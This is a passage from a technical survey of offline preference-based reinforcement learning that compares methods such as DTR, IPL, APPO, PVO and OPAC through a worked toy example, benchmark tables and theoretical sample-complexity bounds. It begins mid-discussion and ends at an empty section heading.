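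A return-conditioned sequence model, such as Decision Transformer, avoids the mistake. It learns to predict the recorded action from recent states and actions and the return-to-go, which is the sum of rewards from that point to the end of the recording. The recordings that start in $s_1$ are $s_1$–$s_3$–$s_5$ and $s_1$–$s_4$–$s_6$, and the first has the higher total, so the model goes to $s_3$ when given a high target return.

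The same caution lowers the return when the estimated rewards are right. In the L/R example, a sequence model conditioned on the highest recorded return reproduces RR and earns 2 with any of the three estimates in the table, because the total for RR is always 2. Value learning earns 3, 2 or −1, depending on the estimate.

### Mixing the two methods

Tu and colleagues combine them in a method called DTR, short for the title of their paper. Its policy is a Decision Transformer, and a separate network learns $Q$ from the estimated rewards by TD learning. The policy minimises

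$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DT}} - w\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t Q(s_t,\hat a_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{DT}}$ is the error in imitating the recordings and $\hat a_t$ is the policy's own action. The weight $w$ starts at zero and grows steadily during training, so the policy first learns to follow good recordings and only later looks for improvements on them. When it acts, DTR asks the transformer for five different returns, from half to twice the highest in the data, and takes whichever of the resulting actions has the highest $Q$.

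DTR also rescales the estimated rewards. Tu and colleagues noticed that a fitted reward model gave nearly the same reward to every step, which gave the value learner little information about which steps were better. Rescaling enlarges the differences between steps, but also the errors. They therefore train three reward models, rescale each one's estimates separately and average the results. Averaging preserves the differences the models agree on and partly cancels the rest.

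The main test used nine locomotion datasets, and crowdsourced workers made 2,000 comparisons of 200-step segments for each. The table gives average scores. Its true-reward column has the scores Kostrikov and colleagues reported for three of the algorithms on the same kinds of data.

| Method | Rewards from human comparisons | True rewards |
|---|---|---|
| DTR | 82.9 | – |
| Transformer with a fixed $Q$ term | 78.3 | – |
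| Flow-to-Better, which generates improved trajectories | 77.4 | – |
| IQL | 73.3 | 76.9 |
| Decision Transformer | 67.5 | 74.7 |
| TD3+BC, TD learning with an imitation term | 51.9 | 75.3 |

DTR scored highest, although Tu and colleagues took several of the competing scores from earlier papers instead of running those methods. A simpler mixture with a fixed weight and no rescaling reached 78.3. Adding only the growing weight raised this to 80.3, adding only the rescaling raised it to 79.6, and adding both raised it to 82.9. The rescaling also raised TD3+BC from 51.9 to 64.1, but IQL by only a point. Rescaling clearly hurt when the true rewards were used, so it helps with poor reward estimates but is not a general improvement.

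DTR scored 49 on average across six datasets from three tasks with a simulated hand, compared with 41 for Decision Transformer and 38 for IQL. It led on opening a door and hammering a nail, but Decision Transformer was ahead on both pen-turning datasets.

These scores only partly support Tu and colleagues' explanation. If inaccurate stitching were the main problem, estimated rewards should hurt IQL more than Decision Transformer, but across the two papers IQL lost 4 points and Decision Transformer lost 7. The gap may mean little because the papers' implementations differ, but there is no sign that Decision Transformer was more robust. Its returns-to-go are also sums of estimated rewards, and most recordings never appear in a comparison. Locomotion is also a weak test of stitching, because these datasets contain many good recordings.

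Ant Maze is a better test. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) ran IQL there on rewards learned from only ten comparisons of 50-step segments. Its full method chooses informative comparisons and also makes the value learner more cautious. With this method, IQL scored 62 and 69 on the two medium datasets, not far below the 71 and 70 that Kostrikov and colleagues reported with true rewards. On the two large datasets it scored 28 and 22, compared with 40 and 48. Stitching evidently can still work when the rewards contain some error. But with the reward-model pipeline of Shin and colleagues and the same number of comparisons, IQL scored 0 on both medium datasets. The two methods differ in how they choose comparisons and in how cautious the value learner is, so these scores don't show how much of the gap came from better rewards.

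A policy can score well even when it is trained on poor rewards. Yang and colleagues gave the value learner a reward of zero for every step, which makes all advantages zero, so IQL just imitates the data. On a pushing task this scored 57.5, against 59.1 with learned rewards. On a soccer task, even the true rewards with their signs reversed scored 44.0, against 45.4. The learned rewards mattered far more on a sweeping task, where they raised the score from 29.0 to 78.5.

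### Pessimism about data

Offline algorithms have a standard defence against overestimates, which is to prefer low values where the data give little support. The simplest version subtracts a penalty at every step. In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it takes the form

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[\hat V(s')\big] - \Gamma(s,a),$$

where $\hat P$ is the estimated chance of each next state and $\Gamma$ grows with the uncertainty about that step. An action that was tried once, with a lucky result, then loses to one that did nearly as well a thousand times.

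Penalties at every step can add up to far more caution than the data call for. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a less wasteful version. For each policy $\pi$, they keep every candidate value function $f$ whose estimated Bellman error on the data, $\mathcal{E}(f,\pi)$, is at most a small threshold $\varepsilon$. They take the lowest value that any of these functions gives to the starting state $s_0$, and choose the policy for which this lowest value is highest:

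$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi\; \min_{f:\;\mathcal{E}(f,\pi)\le\varepsilon} f(s_0,\pi).$$

Here $f(s_0,\pi)$ is the value at the initial state $s_0$ when $\pi$ chooses the action. A single function $f$ must be consistent with all the recorded transitions at once, so it can't take worst-case values at two consecutive steps if the data rule out that combination.

With $n$ recorded transitions, the chosen policy falls short of any competing policy $\pi$ by at most about

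$$\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \log(N/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value, $C_\pi$ measures how poorly the data cover the steps that $\pi$ takes, $N$ is the number of combinations of value function and policy under consideration, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. The data need to cover only the policy that one hopes to match, whereas a learner without pessimism needs coverage of every policy it might choose by mistake. The guarantee assumes that the candidate functions can represent the results of Bellman updates. Searching through all policies is also impractical, so Xie and colleagues give a second algorithm that improves one policy in small steps. Its guarantee shrinks more slowly, with the fifth root of $n$, and they left tests on benchmarks to future work.

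### Pessimism about rewards

Xie and colleagues assume that the data contain true rewards. If the data contain estimates instead, the true value function has a Bellman error of $r - \hat r$ at each step. That error stays the same as the number of transitions $n$ grows, while the threshold $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. With enough unlabelled data, the algorithm discards the true value function and keeps only those that are consistent with the estimated rewards. The lowest remaining value is no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the true value.

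The L/R example has this problem. Each action makes up half of the records at its step, so with many recordings, a learner that corrects only for gaps in the data has nothing to correct. If the reward model estimates −1 and 3, the learner still chooses LR.

A learner that is also pessimistic about the rewards considers every estimate that fits the labels. Under the three estimates in the table, RL and LR could each be worth 3, 1 or −1, while RR is always worth 2. The learner therefore chooses RR, which has the best worst case. This avoids the worst path but misses the best one, because the labels don't distinguish RL from LR.

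Tu and colleagues analyse an algorithm of this kind. It keeps every reward model that explains the labels nearly as well as the best one and optimises the policy against the least favourable. Because comparisons reveal only differences between returns, the algorithm measures each policy's return relative to that of a reference policy. Their bound on the loss has one part that shrinks as the number of labelled pairs grows and another that shrinks as the total number of recorded steps grows, so adding unlabelled recordings reduces only the second part.

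DTR leaves out this form of pessimism. Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the set of plausible reward models is hard to construct for neural networks, and that most earlier methods left it out too. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee DTR's performance.

Yang and colleagues prove a bound that splits in the same way, but to simplify the analysis they estimate the return of a whole trajectory instead of the reward of each step. In practice, they train several reward models and a value function for each, and lower the discount factor where the values differ most. If the next state has an estimated value of 50, it adds 49.5 to the current state's estimate with a discount factor of 0.99, and 35 with a factor of 0.7. Lowering the factor is cautious only when values are positive, as they are here because the rewards are assumed to be between 0 and 1. With a penalty at every step, it would make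 an uncertain future look better. The values can also be similar but wrong, since models trained on the same labels can all have the same error.

On seven robot-arm tasks with ten comparisons each, Preference Transformer had an average score of 46. Lowering the discount factor, with randomly chosen comparisons, brought the average to 58. Choosing more informative comparisons as well brought it to 83. On the peg-insertion task, lowering the discount factor alone didn't help (14, against 17 for Preference Transformer), but with more informative comparisons the score rose to 79.

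## Can a value function be fitted to the comparisons themselves?

Ordinary value learning takes every step reward from the reward model at face value, including those that the labels barely constrain. A few methods bring the comparisons into the fitting of the value function instead. They use the rearranged Bellman equation, which turns any $Q$ and $V$ into a step reward:

$$r_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V(s')\big].$$

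This implied reward is what the action must have earned if the values are right. Suppose that in the L/R example a learner values R at 2 and L at 1 at step one, and R at 1 and L at 0 at step two. The second state is worth 1, so the implied rewards at step one are $2 - 1 = 1$ for R and $1 - 1 = 0$ for L. They are the same at step two. The implied return is therefore 2 for RR and 0 for LL, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the judge prefers RR with probability 0.88, which matches the labels. If the prediction were wrong, the learner could correct $Q$ directly.

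### Inverse preference learning

Hejna and Sadigh (2023), in *Inverse Preference Learning*, used this idea to do without a reward model. Their method, IPL, replaces $\hat r$ with $r_Q$ in the usual logistic loss and fits $Q$ to the labels. They prove that for a fixed policy and a discount factor below 1, each $Q$-function corresponds to exactly one reward function, so learning only $Q$ loses no information.

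A $Q$-function can fit the labels and still describe the values of a bad policy, so IPL alternates between two updates. The first fits $Q$ to the preferences, given the current $V$. The second moves $V$ towards the values of the better recorded actions, as in implicit Q-learning (IQL). The preference update needs labelled segments, but the $V$ update can also use unlabelled recordings.

The labels don't determine whether a constant has been added to every reward, so IPL also needs a penalty on the squared implied rewards to keep the values from growing without limit. Removing the penalty lowered the success rate on a can-moving task from 58% to 14% and a simulated walker's score from 60 to 5.

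The penalty makes the solution unique, but not necessarily correct. Hejna and Sadigh prove that, with finitely many states and actions, IPL converges to the best policy for the reward function that minimises the logistic loss plus the penalty. Fitting a reward model with the same penalty and then learning values exactly would give the same policy, so IPL needs one fewer network but assigns credit in the same way. If the records contain only LL and RR, the squared penalty is smallest when R has the same reward at both steps, so IPL chooses RR.

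In the original tests, IPL nearly matched the pipeline it was meant to simplify, a reward model followed by IQL. On eight datasets with human labels, IPL averaged 79, compared with 84 for the pipeline. The pipeline scored higher on six of the eight, mostly by small margins. IPL used 20% fewer parameters, and its results varied less between random seeds. On five robot-arm tasks from Meta-World with 1,000 simulated labels, IPL had an average success rate of 49%, compared with 48% for the pipeline.

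IPL did much worse in later tests. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, built new datasets for eight Meta-World tasks because policies trained on wrong rewards can score well on older benchmark data. Four of the eight human-labelled datasets in the original IPL tests came from such a benchmark. On the new data with 1,000 labels, IPL's average success rate was 30%, compared with 44% for a reward model followed by IQL. On a drawer-opening task used in both studies, IPL succeeded 79% of the time in the original study and 29% in the later one, while the reward-model version succeeded 87% and 96% of the time.

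The recordings may explain part of the difference. Hejna and Sadigh used scripted policies of varying quality, including noisy experts, while Choi and colleagues used the stored experience of agents that were still learning. Hejna and Sadigh also reported the highest point on each learning curve, whereas Choi and colleagues averaged the performance of the last five policies, which penalises a method whose performance peaks and then falls. Hejna and Sadigh had already noted that IPL could be unstable because $Q$ has to fit the preferences and the best policy at once, which keeps changing the implied reward during training.

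### A policy and an opponent

Kang and Oh (2025), in *Adversarial Policy Optimization for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, kept the reward model but changed how the value function uses it. Their method, APPO, is a practical substitute for the pessimistic learner that considers every reward function consistent with the labels. APPO sets up a game in which an opponent chooses a reward function $r$ that makes the current policy $\pi$ look bad compared with the recorded behaviour $\mu$, but pays a penalty for departing from the fitted $\hat r$. With $R$ and $\hat R$ for the returns under $r$ and $\hat r$, the opponent minimises

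$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R(\tau)] + c\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\tau'\sim\mu}\Big|\big[R(\tau)-R(\tau')\big] - \big[\hat R(\tau)-\hat R(\tau')\big]\Big|,$$

where $c$ sets the size of the penalty. The policy then shifts towards actions that are valuable under the opponent's reward, and the two take turns.

The penalty applies only to differences between totals, so the opponent can move reward from one step to another without increasing the penalty if those differences stay the same. If only LL and RR were recorded, the opponent can make any policy that treats the two steps differently look bad. With a large enough penalty, the game therefore ends at RR, which the pessimistic learner also chose.

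The first term seems to require running $\pi$, which an offline learner can't do. APPO avoids this by having the opponent choose a value function $f$ instead of a reward. Given $\pi$, the function $f$ implies a reward, and the difference in return between $\pi$ and $\mu$ becomes a sum over recorded states:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R(\tau)] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu}[R(\tau)] = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[f(s_t,\pi) - f(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

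Here $f(s_t,\pi)$ is the average value of the actions that $\pi$ would choose in $s_t$. We can estimate every term on the right-hand side from the recordings.

### Preference-based value optimisation

A year later, Kang and Oh (2026), in *Offline Preference-Based Value Optimization*, removed the opponent. Their new method, PVO, defines $V(s)$ as the highest $Q(s,a)$ in each state, so the implied reward assumes that the best action follows. PVO has four steps:

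1. Fit a reward model $\hat r$ to the labels with the logistic loss.
2. Fit a model of the transitions to the recordings.
3. Fit $Q$ by minimising the value alignment loss over pairs of recorded trajectories, labelled or not.
4. In each state, take the action with the highest $Q$.

With $R_Q(\tau)$ for the sum of the implied rewards along a trajectory, the value alignment loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}}(Q) = \sum_{(\tau,\tau')}\Big(\big[R_Q(\tau)-R_Q(\tau')\big]-\big[\hat R(\tau)-\hat R(\tau')\big]\Big)^2.$$

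PVO fits $Q$ to the differences in return that the reward model predicts, rather than to the labels as IPL does, so it can learn from pairs that nobody compared. Its squared loss has a finite target for each difference, whereas the logistic loss keeps decreasing as the gap between the totals grows.

The loss has a second form that makes it easier to compare with TD learning. Let $e_t = Q(s_t,a_t) - \hat r(s_t,a_t) - \mathbb{E}[V(s_{t+1})]$ be the Bellman error at one step. Then

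$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{VA}}(Q) = \sum_{(\tau,\tau')}\Big(\sum_{t\in\tau}e_t-\sum_{t\in\tau'}e_t\Big)^2.$$

TD learning minimizes each squared error $e_t^2$ separately. The value alignment loss can be zero even when individual errors are large, as long as they add up to the same amount along every trajectory.

Kang and Oh's reason for the change is that fitting a reward model to $M$ labels comes with a guarantee about pairs of trajectories only. With high probability,

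$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\tau'\sim\mu}\Big[\big(\hat R(\tau)-\hat R(\tau')-R(\tau)+R(\tau')\big)^2\Big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{k^2\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{M}.$$

Here $R$ is the true return, $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward functions, and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of failure. The constant $k$ is large when some pairs are so unequal that their labels are almost certain. More labels shrink the error in the differences between totals, but the error at a single step may stay large, as it does for the even split in the L/R example. The squared Bellman error contains $\hat r(s_t,a_t)$ at every step, so TD learning fits $Q$ closely to per-step reward estimates that this guarantee doesn't cover.

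Kang and Oh conclude that the squared Bellman error is "not compatible" with learning from preferences. Their argument shows that one standard guarantee doesn't carry over to single steps, so the conclusion is too strong if it means that TD learning can't work. Other arguments can replace that guarantee in some settings. Jia and colleagues' result does so when the data comes from a single policy, an assumption PVO's theory also makes.

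### What the loss constrains

Suppose that transitions are deterministic, there is no discounting, and both trajectories run from the same starting state to the end of the task. Write $A_Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$ for the advantage. Nothing remains to be earned after the end, so the implied rewards along a trajectory add up to

$$R_Q(\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\big[Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\big] = V(s_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{H}A_Q(s_t,a_t).$$

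The value of each later state appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, hidden in the advantages. Both trajectories share $V(s_1)$, which cancels too. The loss for a pair is therefore zero exactly when

$$\sum_{t\in\tau}A_Q(s_t,a_t)-\sum_{t\in\tau'}A_Q(s_t,a_t) = \hat R(\tau)-\hat R(\tau').$$

Each preference pair gives one equation relating the summed advantages of its two trajectories, just as DPO's loss depends on summed log-ratios. This equation does not determine $V$ at states in the middle of a trajectory. Changing $V$ there only applies reward shaping to the implied rewards, so the policy stays the same, although $Q$ may no longer predict future returns.

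Defining $V$ as the highest $Q$ requires the best action in every state to have an advantage of 0 and no action to have a positive one. But this doesn't determine how the comparison between LL and RR splits credit across the two steps. If R is better than L by $d_1$ at step one and by $d_2$ at step two, the pair again gives $d_1 + d_2 = 2$. Differences of 3 and −1 satisfy this equation, giving R advantages of 0 at step one and −1 at step two. Differences of −1 and 3 also satisfy it, giving R advantages of −1 and 0. Both solutions respect the constraint, so which one training finds depends on which other trajectories overlap with these, how the network generalises and where training starts.

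If a learner stores each value of $Q$ separately and starts them all at zero, the value alignment loss pushes R up equally at both steps. Training then ends with $d_1 = d_2 = 1$, whatever the reward model estimated for each step. The table compares this result with that of TD learning for the three earlier reward estimates, all of which fit the labels.

| Estimated reward for R, steps one and two | TD learning: path and true return | Value alignment: path and true return |
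|---|---|---|
| 3, −1 (correct) | RL, 3 | RR, 2 |
| 1, 1 | RR, 2 | RR, 2 |
| −1, 3 | LR, −1 | RR, 2 |

In this example, value alignment discards the reward model's division of credit and splits the total evenly. This protects the learner from a bad division, but the learner loses a point when the division is right.

The protection disappears if the unlabelled recordings also include RL and LR. The loss then compares their estimated returns too, which determines $d_1$ and $d_2$ separately. Value alignment therefore learns the same advantages as TD learning, so with the estimates of −1 and 3 it also chooses LR. More generally, a $Q$ with no Bellman error at any step always has zero value alignment loss, so the new loss never rules out the TD solution, though it may allow others.

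### Using one recorded next state

The version of PVO that Kang and Oh tested is IQL, with $\kappa = 0.7$ and one loss replaced. It trains $Q$ on pairs of 25-step segments with the value alignment loss, using

$$R_{Q,V}(\tau) = \sum_{l=1}^{25}\big[Q(s_l,a_l)-\gamma V(s_{l+1})\big].$$

Segments begin and end in different states, so the values of those states no longer cancel. The loss therefore also links the value of a segment's first state to that of the state 25 steps later.

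This formula uses the value of the recorded next state instead of an average over possible next states, so the learner doesn't need a transition model. This introduces an error when transitions are random. In the earlier gamble, a risky action wins 10 one time in five and otherwise loses 1. If the payoff comes one step after the choice, the risky action is worth 1.2 and the state after a win is worth 10. With the correct average, the implied return of a winning trajectory is correctly $(1.2 - 1.2) + 10 = 10$. With the recorded next state, it is $(1.2 - 10) + 10 = 1.2$, which puts an error of 8.8 into the loss even though the values are right.

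TD learning also uses recorded next states, but this causes no problem there because each transition has its own squared error, and averaging over wins and losses makes 1.2 the best estimate for the risky action. The value alignment loss has a single error for the whole trajectory, so the update also raises $Q$ in the state after a win, where the value was already correct.

To check whether this mattered in practice, Kang and Oh trained a transition model and sampled next states from it. The average success rate changed by about 2 percentage points or less in each of four settings, rising in two and falling in two. However, simulated robot arms move almost deterministically, so the test provides little evidence about tasks with a lot of randomness.

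### What the guarantees assume

PVO and APPO both come with a bound on the data needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return. The bound on labelled pairs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for both methods. The bound on unlabelled pairs grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ for PVO and $1/\varepsilon^4$ for APPO, so halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies it by four for PVO and by 16 for APPO.

In exchange, PVO needs better coverage. APPO's theorem requires a constant $C$ such that no trajectory is more than $C$ times as likely under the best policy as in the data. The data only have to cover that one policy. PVO's theorem uses a constant that involves every policy the algorithm might return. Let $D_Q(\tau,\tau')$ be the difference in implied return between two trajectories minus the difference in true return. The constant is

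$$C_\mu = \sup_{\pi,\,Q}\;\frac{\big|\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi,\;\tau'\sim\mu}[D_Q(\tau,\tau')]\big|}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\tau'\sim\mu}[D_Q(\tau,\tau')^2]}},$$

where $Q$ ranges over all the candidate value functions and $\pi$ over all the policies that take the highest-valued action under one of them. A small $C_\mu$ means that an implied reward that is accurate on recorded pairs can't be far wrong about any of these policies.

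The proof relies on the fact that always taking the action with the highest $Q$ is optimal for the reward that $Q$ implies. The chosen policy's true return can therefore fall short of the best only if the implied reward underrates the best policy or overrates the chosen one. Nobody knows in advance which policy the algorithm will choose, so the data must cover every candidate. APPO's opponent lowers the estimated value of poorly supported policies, so APPO needs less coverage. Kang and Oh also prove a guarantee for a version of APPO that uses the value alignment loss. This guarantee requires coverage of the best policy only, but the number of unlabelled pairs again grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$.

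When the data contain only LL and RR, neither theorem gives a useful guarantee. APPO's constant is infinite because the best trajectory, RL, never occurs. PVO's constant is also infinite, because the even split has no error on the recorded pairs but is wrong about RL.

The theorems also assume that the candidate functions include the true reward, the true transitions and the value function of every policy, and that the learner finds the exact minimum of its loss. The tested version of PVO uses segments, recorded next states and weighted imitation, which the theory doesn't cover. The imitation probably matters a great deal, because it keeps the policy close to recorded actions and nothing in the theoretical algorithm does this.

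### Tests in simulated control

Kang and Oh tested PVO on the eight Meta-World tasks that Choi and colleagues prepared. A program labelled pairs of 25-step segments by their true returns and declared a tie when the returns were close. The "replay" data came from agents during training, and a second set mixed data from expert policies, random policies and policies trained for other tasks. The table gives average success rates in percent.

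| Method | Replay, 500 labels | Replay, 1,000 labels | Mixed, 500 labels | Mixed, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVO | 66 | 69 | 68 | 73 |
| Reward model, then IQL | 54 | 59 | 58 | 68 |
| APPO | 54 | 56 | 26 | 23 |
| Preference Transformer | 41 | 39 | – | – |
| IPL | 24 | 30 | – | – |
| DPPO | 15 | 16 | – | – |

Kang and Oh ran PVO, IQL and APPO themselves, with five random seeds each, and copied the other scores from Choi and colleagues, which may put those other methods at a disadvantage. A reward model followed by IQL averaged 42% on the replay data in the experiments of Choi and colleagues, 50% in the APPO paper and 56% in the PVO paper, although all three used the same tasks and numbers of labels. This 14-point spread is larger than PVO's 11-point lead over the same method.

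The PVO paper's own comparison with IQL is fairer, because both methods use the same networks and settings. On the replay data, PVO did better than IQL in 14 of 16 combinations of task and label count. About three fifths of its total lead came from two button-pressing tasks, where IQL did badly. On the easier of these, with 1,000 labels, PVO succeeded in 43% of attempts and IQL in 20%.

On the mixed data, PVO's higher average is misleading. IQL did better in nine of the 16 combinations, PVO in six, and they tied in one. PVO's lead comes mostly from the dial-turning task, where it scored 73% and 77% while IQL scored 14% and 27%. Without that task, the lead shrinks from 8 points to 1.

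APPO's results varied far more. With 1,000 labels on the replay data, it beat PVO on both button-pressing tasks, but it succeeded at sweeping in only 17% of attempts, compared with 94% for PVO and 99% for IQL. On the mixed data, it succeeded at sweeping in less than 4% of attempts with either number of labels.

On the DeepMind Control Suite (DMControl), a set of simulated movement tasks, PVO clearly beat IQL only on the cheetah-running task. The table gives average returns over five seeds.

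| Task | PVO, 500 labels | IQL, 500 labels | PVO, 1,000 labels | IQL, 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, running | 465 | 300 | 500 | 358 |
| Walker, walking | 792 | 927 | 895 | 931 |
| Quadruped, walking | 211 | 213 | 188 | 176 |

Kang and Oh also varied the number of labels from 100 to 2,000, but only on the replay data for the dial-turning task. They report that PVO's performance hardly dropped even at about 100 labels. With 1,000 labels, PVO scored 84% on this data, while IQL with the true rewards had scored 75% in the study by Choi and colleagues. Because learned rewards can beat the true ones on this task, it isn't a demanding test of how many labels a method needs.

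### Does the loss explain the gain?

The most direct evidence for the value alignment loss comes from swapping it into other algorithms. Kang and Oh used it to replace the TD loss in IQL, TD3+BC and XQL, a relative of IQL that estimates $V$ with a different loss. With 1,000 labels on the eight replay datasets, all three algorithms improved. The swap turns IQL into PVO and raised its average from 59% to 69%. The paper shows the gains for the other two only in a chart, which summarises the middle half of the runs.

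Kang and Oh hypothesize that the improvement comes from how the two losses handle an error in the estimated reward. TD learning copies the error into the values of earlier steps, where it can grow. The value alignment loss spreads it over a whole trajectory, which reduces its effect on any one value. The L/R example with only LL and RR shows that this can happen. But the loss can smooth out a reward error only if the recordings leave the division of credit open. The experiments also didn't measure how accurate the step values were under either loss.

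Another explanation is that the new loss spreads information faster. A TD update links the values of neighbouring states, while a 25-step segment links states that are 25 steps apart. This could speed up learning even if every reward were correct. The published comparison used only learned rewards, but training with both losses on the true rewards would help to separate the explanations. If value alignment helped just as much with true rewards, its advantage would have little to do with errors in the reward model.

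A better reward model can help at least as much as a new value loss. Choi and colleagues used the same kind of label but chose the comparisons so that segments could be sorted into ranked lists, and they changed the formula that links returns to preferences. They then ran ordinary IQL on the learned rewards. On the same replay tasks, their method reached 75% with 500 labels and 83% with 1,000, compared with PVO's 66% and 69%. IQL with the true rewards reached 86%. PVO could use the same reward model, since its value loss needs only estimated returns, but Kang and Oh didn't test the combination.

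## How many more trajectories are needed when only whole trajectories are judged?

A better loss or reward model makes fuller use of the labels, but the labels themselves are part of the difficulty. A learner given step rewards can compare two actions by their rewards at that step, while one given only a judgment of the whole trajectory has to find the same difference among the effects of every other step. Ren and Xie calculate that when each trajectory comes with one numerical score, the number of trajectories needed for a given accuracy grows as $H^4$, where $H$ is the number of steps. The known lower bound for step rewards grows as $H^3$, so doubling the length of a task would require 16 times as many trajectories instead of 8.

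Their basic setting provides more information than preferences do. Every step reward lies between 0 and 1, and each recorded trajectory has a label $Y$ between 0 and $H$ that equals its return on average, though any single label can be far off.

### Fitting rewards and values together

The upper bound comes from an algorithm called OPAC, short for outcome-based pessimistic actor-critic. An actor-critic method alternates between estimating the values of the current policy and changing the policy to suit those estimates. For the current policy $\pi$, OPAC chooses a value function $f$ and step rewards $\hat r$ together, by minimising

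$$G(\pi,f)+\beta\,B(\pi,\hat r,f)+\beta\,F(\hat r),$$

where $\beta$ sets the weight on fitting the data. The last term fits the hidden step rewards to the labels. With $\mathbb{E}_D$ for the average over recorded trajectories,

$$F(\hat r)=\mathbb{E}_D\Big[\Big(Y-\sum_{t=1}^{H}\hat r(s_t,a_t)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The middle term keeps the values Bellman-consistent with those rewards. Writing $y_t=\hat r(s_t,a_t)+f(s_{t+1},\pi)$ for the Bellman target,

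$$B(\pi,\hat r,f)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_D\big[(f(s_t,a_t)-y_t)^2\big]-\min_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(g(s_t,a_t)-y_t)^2\big]\Big\}.$$

The subtraction removes the noise from random next states. In the earlier gamble, the risky action is worth 1.2 and leads to a state worth 10 one time in five and to a state worth −1 otherwise, so even the correct value has an average squared error of 19.4. No other function $g$ has a smaller error, so $B$ is still zero for the correct values.

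The first term evaluates the policy pessimistically:

$$G(\pi,f)=\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_D\big[f(s_t,\pi)-f(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

With the correct values, $G$ is the return of $\pi$ minus the return of the recorded behaviour, by the same identity that APPO uses. Minimising $G$ selects rewards and values that fit the data well but make $\pi$ compare poorly with the recorded behaviour. OPAC then multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{f(s,a)/\eta}$, where $\eta$ controls the size of the change, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. After $K$ rounds it has $K$ policies, and at the start of each episode it picks one at random and follows it to the end.

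Pessimistic value learning on a fixed reward model can discard the true values, as explained earlier. OPAC chooses $\hat r$ and $f$ together, so it can pair the true values with the true rewards, and this pair fits both the labels and the transitions.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The true step rewards must be among the candidates for $\hat r$. For every policy, some candidate $f$ must nearly satisfy that policy's Bellman equation. Applying a Bellman update to any candidate $f$, with any candidate reward, must give a function close to some candidate. This condition is demanding because adding a candidate to the class can break it. Finally, all the trajectories must be sampled independently from one policy whose choices depend only on the current state.

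The data need to cover only the best policy $\pi^*$. Let $C$ be the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often $\pi^*$ takes an action in a state and how often the data do. With at least as many rounds as trajectories, and leaving out logarithms, Ren and Xie prove that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;H^2\sqrt{\frac{C}{n}},$$

so about $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return. If the tolerated loss is a fixed share of the maximum return $H$, the number of trajectories grows as $H^2$.

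### A chain that requires $H^4$ trajectories

The matching lower bound uses a task with one state per step and two actions, both of which lead to the next state. At each step, one action earns $(1+\Delta)/2$ on average and the other earns $(1-\Delta)/2$, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The recorded policy chooses each action with probability $1/2$, so $C$ is 2. The label is $H$ with probability equal to the trajectory's return divided by $H$, and 0 otherwise.

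The learner can choose between the actions at one step by comparing the average label of the trajectories that took each action. The true averages differ by $\Delta$. Each label is close to a coin toss between 0 and $H$, so its standard deviation is about $H/2$, and the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $H/\sqrt n$. Ren and Xie set $\Delta$ to a sixteenth of that standard error. They take a large collection of possible answers, any two of which disagree on at least an eighth of the steps, and prove that no learner can reliably tell them apart from $n$ labels. The learner therefore gets a fixed share of the $H$ steps wrong and loses $\Delta$ at each of them. The total loss is proportional to $H\Delta$, and so to $H^2/\sqrt n$.

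Neither the transitions, which are known, nor the coverage, which is good, can explain the difficulty. Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of $H$ to compressing $H$ rewards into one label. But the comparison of $H^4$ with $H^3$ is between the hardest known task for one kind of learner and the hardest for the other. The same calculation for three kinds of feedback shows that learning from noisy step rewards on this chain is much easier than a rate of $H^3$ would imply.

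| What the learner sees | Standard error for one step | Trajectories required, up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| A random reward of 0 or 1 at each step | $1/\sqrt n$ | $H^2/\varepsilon^2$ |
| The sum of those rewards | $\sqrt{H/n}$ | $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ |
| A label of 0 or $H$ | $H/\sqrt n$ | $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ |

Adding up the rewards accounts for one factor of $H$, because the sum includes the noise from every step. The other factor comes from allowing the label to be far noisier than a sum of independent rewards. If the label were exactly the trajectory's expected return, $H$ suitably different trajectories would be enough to work out every $\Delta$. The $H^4$ rate therefore describes a crude, noisy score, such as a pass or fail whose probability rises with the return, better than an exact total.

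The gap between the upper and lower bounds is also wider than their exponents suggest. OPAC's full bound on $n$ includes the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, rewards and value functions. On the chain, each possible answer has its own reward function, and the proof uses at least $e^{H/8}$ of them, so the logarithm is proportional to $H$ and the bound becomes $H^5/\varepsilon^2$. A learner can solve the chain with $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories by averaging labels as above, but the general theorem doesn't show that this many are enough for OPAC.

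The two bounds describe how the number of trajectories needed grows as tasks get longer, but they don't predict how many a real task would take. For 100 steps and a million trajectories, the lower bound implies only that the loss is at least about 0.01, out of a possible return of 100.

### Preferences and the flat end of the curve

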